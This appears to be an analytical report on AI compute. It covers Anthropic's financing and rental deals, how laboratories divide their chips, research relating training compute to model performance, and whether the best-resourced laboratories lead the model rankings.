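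*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, according to contracts attached to Anthropic's IPO filing. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. At that rate, a $1 billion debt grows to about $1.56 billion in five years if Anthropic pays nothing.

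These deals let a developer use chips years before its own income could pay for them. They also give suppliers some influence over which project gets ahead, since two equally good laboratories will grow at very different speeds if only one has backing from Amazon or Broadcom. But the suppliers want to sell chips and are not trying to pick a single winner. Amazon now rents computing capacity to OpenAI as well.

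### Renting from a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic rented xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's IPO filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion per month until May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the capacity became available. Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

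Anthropic got the machines almost immediately but probably paid a high price for them. If the $15 billion per year had bought only Colossus 1, the price would have been $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, but the deal also included part of Colossus 2, so the true figure is lower. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when it had roughly a million H100-equivalents on average, so it paid a little under $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI also thinks Anthropic may have paid a large premium.

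SpaceX kept enough of Colossus 2 to train its next model, Grok 5, and planned to expand the site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. So it gave up some compute in the short term but gained income that could pay for new chips. Both companies must have been satisfied, because they kept signing deals until October. The deals, including the first in May, are worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Google.

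The Colossus deal weakens the simplest version of the claim that hardware decides. SpaceX had a leading data centre and chose to rent it to a competitor, although Sastry and colleagues are right that the owner of a chip can keep others from using it. Google does much the same when it supplies Anthropic with TPUs. An owner with fewer customers for its own models can earn more by renting out its machines, and the developer with the most customers can afford to pay the most. But SpaceX could still withdraw part of Anthropic's compute at three months' notice, at least under the original terms.

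### How a promise to pay becomes chips

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold per year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI still spends more, with a budget of about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If both growth rates continued, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in about a year.

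Neither company had the income to pay for this growth when it placed the orders. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in US data centres, although its revenue was less than $9 billion per year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows the money for the TPUs, which works like this:

1. Anthropic promises to lease more than a gigawatt of TPU systems for five years.
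2. A company created for this one purpose, AI XPV Platform, arranges to borrow $34.5 billion from investment funds and banks on the strength of that promise.
3. AI XPV Platform buys the TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, which pays rent. The rent repays the lenders.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the TPUs. It then covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

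Broadcom's guarantee makes the loan cheaper. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unguaranteed part pays 8.5%. On the $24 billion at the lower rate, the difference is $660 million per year. The guarantee saves at most that much, because the lenders at the lower rate are also repaid first, which itself lowers the rate they charge.

Other lenders have provided $15.2 billion for data centres at five sites to house the TPUs. A company called Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the space to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. The lenders provided the money before construction began, relying on rent that would not be due until the buildings were ready.

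Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit the largest developers in the near future. That seems right for Anthropic, whose revenue rose about fivefold in the five months after the end of 2025. But lenders would lend only $4.5 billion for the TPUs without Broadcom's guarantee. A developer without a supplier's backing would probably have to pay much more to borrow, or grow more slowly.

A shortage of chips may also limit what money can buy. Anthropic and OpenAI used only perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they have been able to grow quickly by outbidding less wealthy users. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, so they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as manufacturers made new chips, unless one took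 chips from the other.

### Ordering too little or too much

A developer has to order compute long before it knows how much it will need. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised unnamed competitors in December 2025 for "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks with their spending. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that investors preferred Anthropic's restraint and had become less interested in OpenAI's shares.

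Then demand for Anthropic's models grew much faster than the company had expected. Parekh, in *AI*, quotes a New York Times report that Amodei had planned for about tenfold growth in 2026, but found in the spring that the company was on pace to grow 80-fold. In April OpenAI told investors that its greater computing capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic.

The 80-fold rate did not last. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion per year, about 7.5 times the rate at the end of 2025. The tenfold yearly growth Anthropic had planned for would have made it about 4 times as large by the middle of that quarter. If revenue is a fair guide to demand, demand was nearly twice what Anthropic had planned for. That is a large error, but far smaller than a comparison of 80 with 10 would imply.

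Anthropic made up the difference by renting at short notice. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its total compute bill. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under longer contracts. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one.

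The headline loss makes the mistake look worse than it was, because it also included $2.0 billion of charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's adjusted profit margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the short-term compute. Anthropic had badly underestimated demand, but it could still cover the shortfall within months by paying for more compute, partly because SpaceX had a data centre to rent.

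Ordering too much could be more dangerous. A company that ordered for 80-fold growth and got only tenfold would be paying for eight times as much compute as it needed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than a sixth of what Anthropic must pay suppliers in the year after September. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough for about two years of payments at that rate.

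For a project that mainly wants to be first, ordering too many chips may still be better than ordering too few. It can use spare chips for research, whereas a project with too few has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2026 that the shortage was forcing the company to make hard decisions about which models to train. However, a project that orders too many could go bankrupt before it reaches transformative capability, so the best order size depends on how soon one expects that capability.

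### Who gets new chips first?

Outsiders can see little of how suppliers ration scarce chips. Anthropic's published contracts omit the price of each group of chips and the amounts of capacity on which some of Amazon's funding depends. Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". But companies selling shares have good reason to list every risk they can think of, so the warning doesn't show that this has happened.

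The announced dates give a better idea of who gets what, and when.

| Way of getting compute | Example | When the capacity becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a finished data centre | Anthropic and Colossus 1 | The month of the contract, May 2026 |
| Lease new chips | Anthropic's TPUs, from the plan of November 2025 | From about August 2026, in stages |
| Sign a long cloud contract | Anthropic and Microsoft | A year after signing |
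| Buy chips from an investor | Anthropic and AMD | 2027 |
| Build a new data centre | OpenAI in Georgia | 2028 |

The TPU lease is the clearest example of first deliveries in 2026. Some of the TPUs were already being installed by mid-August, and the lenders planned to release their money in about 16 stages as more arrived, paying out around $24 billion by summer 2027. In the same quarter, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs than in the previous one, and the total computing power it shipped doubled because it had moved to more powerful chips. Anthropic may therefore have received some of the newest TPUs at about the same time as Google.

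Getting a chip early is not much use until it works. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it. By late 2025 it had reduced this to weeks. Installation time matters a lot when a project is growing quickly. If the number of chips a project has received quadruples every year, a three-month delay means that only 71% of its compute is running at any time. With a three-week delay, 92% is running, which gives the project about 30% more working compute from the same number of chips.

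The same delay affects estimates of the world's compute. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. About 16 million of these were in use if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The delay can also begin before a chip reaches its user, because manufacturers often sell to companies that assemble servers. Cloud companies depend on suppliers too, and in late October 2026, Microsoft told investors that some of the GPUs it rents from others were arriving later than planned.

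### What governments and universities can get

AI companies now have far more computing power for running AI models than most government agencies do. In a May 2026 letter to congressional leaders, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote that the US government had invested too little in computers that can run the best models (Lehane, 2026). He gave Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, as an exception. Because Los Alamos already had the machine, it was able to quickly start running OpenAI's o3 model on it for national security research.

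The letter is not neutral, because OpenAI would benefit if the government bought more computers to run its models, but the spending figures support the letter's argument. Lehane cites a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion to help spy agencies catch up on AI, which is less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The letter is also about running models that companies have already trained, and training a competing model would take much more compute.

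University researchers compete in the same rental market, where prices rose about 30% in early 2026. Raising OpenAI's apparent 2025 price by that much gives roughly $2.40 per H100 per hour, and a university would probably pay more because it buys much less. At that price, a research group with $1 million per year could rent fewer than 50 H100s full time, while OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Fifty H100s at full speed could repeat the training of GPT-3, a 2020 model, in about ten weeks.

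## How does more computing power become a more capable system?

A laboratory with a million chips divides them among four uses: the main training run, reinforcement learning, experiments, and running finished models. Two laboratories with the same hardware can therefore end up with very different systems, depending on how they divide it.

### Four uses for the same chips

In the main training run, or pre-training, a language model learns from a huge body of text, which the developer has split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The compute this takes is roughly

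C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. With GPT-3's 175 billion weights and about 300 billion tokens, this gives roughly 3 × 10^23 operations.

Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The model has to write out many attempts before it can learn from them, and chips do this less efficiently than pre-training because they spend more time fetching weights from memory. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15–35% of their maximum speed in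 pre-training, compared with 5–20% (main text) or 1–10% (appendix) in reinforcement learning. With either range, a dollar usually buys fewer operations in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

Experiments include training small models to compare methods, producing artificial training data, and doing trial runs before a large training run. Laboratories also train some models they never release.

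Running a finished model takes about two operations per weight for each token. At that rate, GPT-3 would have to write 900 billion tokens to use as much compute as its training did. A million users who each received 10,000 tokens a day would reach that total in three months. If the model reasoned before answering and so wrote ten times as many tokens, it would take nine days. The answers might be much better, but the same chips could serve only a tenth as many people.

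Reinforcement learning and generating artificial data both consist largely of running a model, so much of a laboratory's training budget pays for the same kind of work as answering customers' queries.

### How laboratories divide their compute

In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between research and development (R&D) and running models for users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The R&D share, which includes training, was higher in 2024.

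Anthropic seems to give more to R&D. It reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, which Epoch AI treats as its whole R&D compute bill. Its reported revenue and profit margin imply that it spent another $2.7 billion running models for customers, so about 60% of its compute spending went to R&D. These figures come from press reports of the company's own projections. The IPO filing is better evidence. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and used less than a third of it to serve customers.

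That is surprising, because Anthropic was short of compute for customers in the spring. One explanation is that serving them was very profitable. Forlini reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter and had revenue of $11.6 billion. If less than a third of the compute served customers in that quarter too, compute costing under $1.9 billion brought in all the revenue, and much of the remaining revenue could pay for research.

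Companies use R&D compute for much more than training the models they release. Denain and Wu compared three companies' total spending on R&D compute with the estimated cost of their final training runs, meaning the pre-training and later training that produced released models.

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs | Left for other R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
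| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. The final-run figures are rough. The estimated cost for one MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, ranges from $5 million to $51 million, and without the Hailuo models, the share MiniMax spent on final runs would be about 12%. The percentages measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

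Even so, the table suggests that finding out what to train costs several times as much as training it. A competitor that knew everything OpenAI learned in 2024 might have matched its released models for about $500 million instead of $5 billion. Competitors learn a good deal from publications, rumours and the behaviour of the leader's models. They can also train on the leader's output (distillation). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose.

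Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should need fewer experiments, and so should spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu say three companies are too few to settle it. Even if followers do need fewer experiments, that only helps them reach what the leader has already achieved, so a project that wants to be first has to run its own.

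### Why the largest budget reaches each level first

Pilz and colleagues write performance p as f_a(f_h(i)), where f_h converts investment i into compute and f_a converts compute into performance. Both steps get more efficient over time. Between 2006 and 2021, the operations per dollar of chips used for AI doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates would cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 3.6 per year.

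Actual costs fell about as fast. The cost of training a program to classify ImageNet pictures with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold per year. Two years after GPT-3 came out, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price.

Suppose that costs keep falling tenfold every two years, and that each tenfold increase in effective spending adds one point to a model's performance. Then

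p = log₁₀(e × i)

where e is the efficiency of the whole process. It starts at 1 and rises tenfold every two years. Solving for the budget gives i = 10^p / e, so the cost of reaching any fixed level falls tenfold every two years. This is the access effect. With a fixed budget, p rises by one point every two years, which is the performance effect. The two effects are the same improvement, seen once as a lower price and once as a better product.

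Three invented projects with constant budgets would then score as follows:

| Yearly budget | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| $100 million | 8 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| $1 million | 6 | 7 | 9 | 11 |

If an important ability appears at 11 points, the richest project has it in year 2, the second in year 6 and the poorest in year 10. By then, the richest is four points ahead of the poorest. The order does not depend on the logarithm, because the richest project crosses every threshold first whenever a larger budget buys more performance and everyone has the same prices and methods.

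A performance ceiling lets trailing projects catch up eventually. Suppose that nothing above 12 points is possible or useful. For example, a voice-controlled device that accepts only a fixed set of commands gains nothing from recognising rare words. The richest project reaches 12 in year 4, the second in year 8 and the poorest in year 12, after which all three are equal. But the richest project still reached 11 first. A ceiling affects who is first only if the leader stops investing before it reaches the goal.

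Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions, and most of the changes favour better-funded projects. Large investors had been doubling their spending on training about every two years. If only the $10 billion project did this, it would gain an extra 0.3 points every two years, and its lead over the $100 million project would grow from 2 points to 3.5 by year 10.

Large investors can also hire more researchers and keep their findings secret. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. But a smaller project can keep its methods secret too. In the table, the $100 million project would need methods 100 times as efficient to match its rival, which would be hard to achieve. If its rival had only twice the budget, methods slightly more than twice as efficient would put it ahead. So the argument is strong when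 budgets are very unequal and much weaker when they are close.

### How much of a model's score comes from compute?

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure the contributions of compute and methods, using 809 language models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with the scores corrected for guessing. They calculated each model's training compute with the formula 6 × N × D and fitted this equation:

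ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

Here y is the score as a fraction, so the left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The last three terms stand for shared progress, the developer's own techniques (the "secret sauce" of the title) and effects specific to the individual model.

The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or about 2.2. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1. With ten times the compute, its odds would be 2.2 to 1 and its score 2.2/3.2, or about 69%.

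The effect was smaller for large models. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at major developers' models with more than the median amount of compute, the coefficient fell to 0.47. This number is arguably more relevant to a race between leading laboratories, though it comes from just 61 models.

| Score before | Score with ten times the compute, all models | The same, larger models of major developers |
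|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 15% |
| 30% | 49% | 41% |
| 50% | 69% | 61% |
| 70% | 84% | 79% |
| 90% | 95% | 93% |

The other terms can also be expressed as the amount of extra compute that would raise the score equally. An effect of size d has the same effect on the score as multiplying compute by 10^(d/0.79). The period effect for the most recent models was 0.69, so roughly two years of shared progress raised scores as much as using about 7.5 times the compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently as they did.

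Microsoft's figure overstates the efficiency of its small Phi models. The company trained them partly on text that larger models had written, but the formula counts only the compute used to train the small models, not the compute another project used for the larger ones.

Compute efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. After allowing for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. The paper suggests experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as possible reasons.

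#### The best models

To see what drove progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds. Their equation divides the increase like this:

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
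| Developer's own techniques | +0.3 |
| Features of the single model | −1.3 |

Compute accounts for more than the whole increase, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute, date and developer. By a related calculation, compute explains 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The paper's main claim, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, is based on these figures.

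The pattern is almost the opposite for models trained with little compute. The least compute that any major developer used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and shared progress and companies' own techniques contributed about equally. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^27.6, or 4 × 10^27 operations. They relied on a website's estimates for large proprietary models such as this one. The GPT-4.5 estimate looks much too high. An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations per hour, so the training would have taken 2.8 billion H100-hours. At $2 per hour, that is $5.6 billion, more than OpenAI spent on all its R&D compute in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that all the final training runs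 of that period, including GPT-4.5's, cost about $500 million.

If the whole $500 million had gone to GPT-4.5, it would have bought about 3.6 × 10^26 operations, and training compute would have grown about 450-fold since Llama 2 instead of 5,000-fold. That growth would explain about four-fifths of the gain (2.1 of the 2.5 points of log-odds) with the coefficient of 0.79, and about half with the coefficient for larger models. An overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute would also help to explain why the model seemed so inefficient. These corrections are rough, since better data would change the coefficients too, but they suggest that compute was probably the largest single cause of progress at the frontier and that 80–90% is near the top of the plausible range for its share.

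Because the estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that depended on them. Compute was still the main source of progress among the best remaining models. They found similar results on a test of difficult mathematics, where compute's share was about 75%.

#### Explaining progress and picking a winner

Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% was specific to individual models. This is consistent with the frontier result, because Llama 2 and GPT-4.5 came out 19 months apart and differed enormously in compute, which explains most of the gap between them. Two rivals that release models in the same month may differ in compute only by a factor of two, so compute may explain less of the gap between theirs.

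According to the equation, doubling the compute would raise a score of 50% to 56%. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of efficiency within a single company would raise it to 78%. The second figure probably exaggerates the differences between serious attempts at a leading model, because it includes specialised models and any errors in the compute estimates. But it does suggest that a laboratory with twice the compute could easily lose to one with a better-made model. A hundredfold lead, worth 1.6 in log-odds, would be too large for most well-made models to overcome.

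The study has other weaknesses as a test of whether hardware decides:

- The models are not independent. In the main data source, 770 of them derive from only 211 base models, and variants of the same base count as having the same compute.
- Companies that bought more compute were often improving their data and methods at the same time. The developer term assumes that a company's advantage is constant, so gradual improvements may count as an effect of compute. The same problem affects the chess and weather studies.
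- One multiple-choice test is a narrow measure of ability. Answering exam questions is also rather different from working on a software project for a day.
- The authors left out ten reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. Including them made progress at the frontier depend less on training compute, although it was still the largest factor.

The last point has become more important since the data ended in March 2025. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI notes that GPT-5, released that August, used less than GPT-4.5 despite being the better model. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning had become a more efficient way to improve performance than a larger pre-training run. A regression on pre-training compute would attribute the improvement to better technique, even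 though part of it came from the compute used for reinforcement learning and reasoning.

Epoch AI expects training compute to start growing again, since companies have kept building data centres and now have much more compute than their largest training runs need. So GPT-5 suggests that the size of the main training run is no longer a good measure of how much hardware went into a model, and it is poor evidence that hardware stopped mattering.

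### Can a poor laboratory invent better methods?

A project with fewer chips could still win if it found better methods than its rivals. Whether this is realistic depends partly on how much compute it takes to invent a method. Barnett studied 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. For each, he added up the compute used for the original paper's experiments and noted which hardware they ran on.

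Some of the most important ideas took very little:

| Innovation | What it does | Operations in the experiments | Hardware, as a number of H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | Processes all the words of a passage at once | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Makes part of the transformer faster by moving less data | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
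| ZeRO | Spreads a model's training across many chips | Negligible | 50 |

One H100 at 40% of its maximum speed could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in just over a day, for under $100. ZeRO, by contrast, changes how chips share the work without changing the mathematics. The researchers could test it without training a whole model, but they needed many chips at once. A quarter of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, often because they too could be tested without training a whole model.

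Barnett then estimated that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations with only the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with hardware no faster than eight H100s. Renting eight H100s for a year costs around $170,000 at early 2026 prices, which many university groups could afford. Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods in rival countries.

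This seems too optimistic about laboratories with little computing power, and Barnett gives most of the reasons himself. He counted only the experiments in the published papers. Researchers may have tried many ideas before one worked, and the transformer's inventors were at Google, which could easily afford failed experiments. Most papers also tested their method only on small models, so somebody else had to pay to test it on large ones. The catalogue also leaves out reinforcement learning methods and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret.

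Laboratories' spending is some evidence that invention is expensive. OpenAI probably would not have spent $4.5 billion on R&D compute beyond its final training runs in 2024 if eight chips could have done the same job. But part of that money went to artificial data and unreleased models, and a company with plenty of chips has less reason to use them carefully. Barnett thinks researchers under a strict limit would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of improvement.

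The cost of invention is also rising. Excluding innovations that needed negligible compute, the number of operations per paper grew about 2.5-fold per year, while the number a dollar could buy grew only 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. With the H100s running at 40% of maximum speed and costing $2.40 per hour each, this would cost about $1.7 million. A university group with $1 million per year could not complete one such set of experiments in a year. MiniMax's budget for R&D beyond final training runs would pay for about 60 sets, and OpenAI's 2024 budget for over 2,600.

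If progress rises with the square root of research compute, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes, OpenAI's 40 times as much compute would let it make discoveries a little over six times as fast as MiniMax. Progress rises more slowly than compute because many experiments repeat one another, and a good idea can make many others unnecessary.

A poor laboratory that finds a better method must also keep richer ones from using it. DeepSeek had much less hardware than the American leaders and still developed 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, but it published them. In the example of the three budgets, a method that is ten times as efficient adds one point to every project that adopts it, so the order stays the same if all three do. If the $100 million project kept the method to itself, it would score 9 in year 0 and still be a point behind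 the richest. If its rival had only twice its budget, the secret would put it well ahead until the rival discovered the method too.

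## Do the projects with the most hardware lead today?

OpenAI probably had more compute than any other AI laboratory at the end of 2025. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much, but it often had the top-ranked general model in 2026. Google DeepMind, which probably had nearly as much as OpenAI, ranked last among the five largest US laboratories in July 2026 and first in early November.

### Compute and rank

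The table shows how much compute each laboratory could use, in millions of H100-equivalents, and the rank of its best model among the five. The figures for 2025 are Epoch AI's median estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Laboratory | Compute, end of 2025 | Compute, mid-2026 | Rank, March 2026 | Rank, July 2026 | Rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Perhaps 3.0–3.5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
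| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | No estimate | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | At least 1.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | No estimate | 5 | 4 | 4 or 5 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | About 1.1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 |

The 2026 compute figures are much rougher. OpenAI's is based on an assumed steady growth rate of three- to fourfold per year, as its budget and outside forecasts suggest. Anthropic's adds only two known gains to its 2025 total, the Colossus 1 data centre and an expansion of Amazon's site in Indiana, so the true number is probably higher. SpaceXAI's is Epoch AI's estimate of what the company had left after renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

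The July and November ranks come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The current version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table gives ranks because scores from different versions are not comparable. Meta and SpaceXAI share the last two places in November because neither had a model above 50 points in late October, and Google's best model reached 60 soon afterwards.

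The March ranks are from Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Stanford HAI (2026) reports 1,503 points for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI, and does not list Meta in the top tier. These differences are small, since even the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's model only about 53% of the time.

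A rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between compute at the end of 2025 and model rank was −0.2 in March, 0.1 in July, and 0.6 or 0.7 in November. If model ranks had nothing to do with compute, a correlation at least as high as November's would still occur 12–18% of the time. So the table is weak evidence for or against the idea that more hardware goes with better models.

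The ranks are also uncertain. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale, and the best score has risen by about 14 points per year since September 2024. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154, ahead of the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5. But Epoch AI puts the 90% interval for Gemini's score at 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about six months of progress. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164, a difference equal to about seven weeks of progress.

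The order also depends on the task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of Astra in software engineering. By November their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, held the top two places on the ECI, according to an article by Hong (2026) on how well the two models do real work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different benchmark that covers fields such as chip design, biology and finance, though they thought the model was bad at software engineering.

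### Why a parent company's chips are not its laboratory's

Ranking the laboratories by the chips their parent companies own would put Google far ahead. Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind starts with Google's 5.0 million H100-equivalents and makes two reductions:

1. Epoch AI assumes that only 69% of the chips were already running, which leaves 3.4 million.
2. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the half that goes to Google's cloud business, mainly to answer business customers, and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half. Together this is 46% of the total, or 1.6 million.

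The two shares in the second step are mostly guesswork, and DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 1.7 million were running. Many of these ran the recommendation systems that select the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes these systems. Outside analysts thought the systems used about half of Meta's AI chips. Recommendations directly increase Meta's advertising revenue, which is over $200 billion per year, so giving those chips to its AI laboratory would have been expensive.

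OpenAI's figure, by contrast, probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise the figure by as much as 25%. OpenAI could not move those chips to research, so it seems right to exclude them when asking who will build the best model.

### OpenAI's memo to investors

In April 2026 OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame", according to Kim. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the memo after Anthropic announced a more powerful model called Mythos. Both companies were considering going public, so OpenAI had an obvious reason to present its rival as short of chips.

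OpenAI wrote that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 1.4. It expected Anthropic to reach 3–4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7–8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI planned to reach 30 gigawatts by 2030 and described its position as "materially ahead and widening".

Quartz reports that OpenAI also expected its investment in compute to be self-reinforcing. When journalists asked Anthropic for comment, it pointed them to its finance chief's remarks on a new deal for about 3.5 gigawatts starting in 2027.

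The 2025 figures are plausible. Epoch AI uses OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity, with a wide margin of error, and finds that it fits the size of the Amazon data centres built for Anthropic. Spending suggests a larger gap, since Anthropic reportedly spent less than half as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. But Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many Amazon and Google chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's.

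The forecast of a widening gap looks doubtful. By May, some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each at the end of 2026. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter was nearly $10 billion, about 80% of a quarter of OpenAI's $50 billion annual budget, up from 42% in 2025. That increase overstates how much Anthropic caught up, because about half of the bill was for expensive short-term compute.

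OpenAI still had more compute, but its models did not pull ahead. Its GPT-5.5 Pro led the ECI until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. ProPakistani reports that no Anthropic model had led that index since June 2024. The next table shows each company's best model and its score on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Claude Fable 5 (60) | GPT-5.6 Sol (59) | Anthropic |
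| 12 August | Claude Opus 5 (63) | GPT-5.6 Sol (61) | Anthropic |
| 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | GPT-6 Astra (57) | Anthropic |
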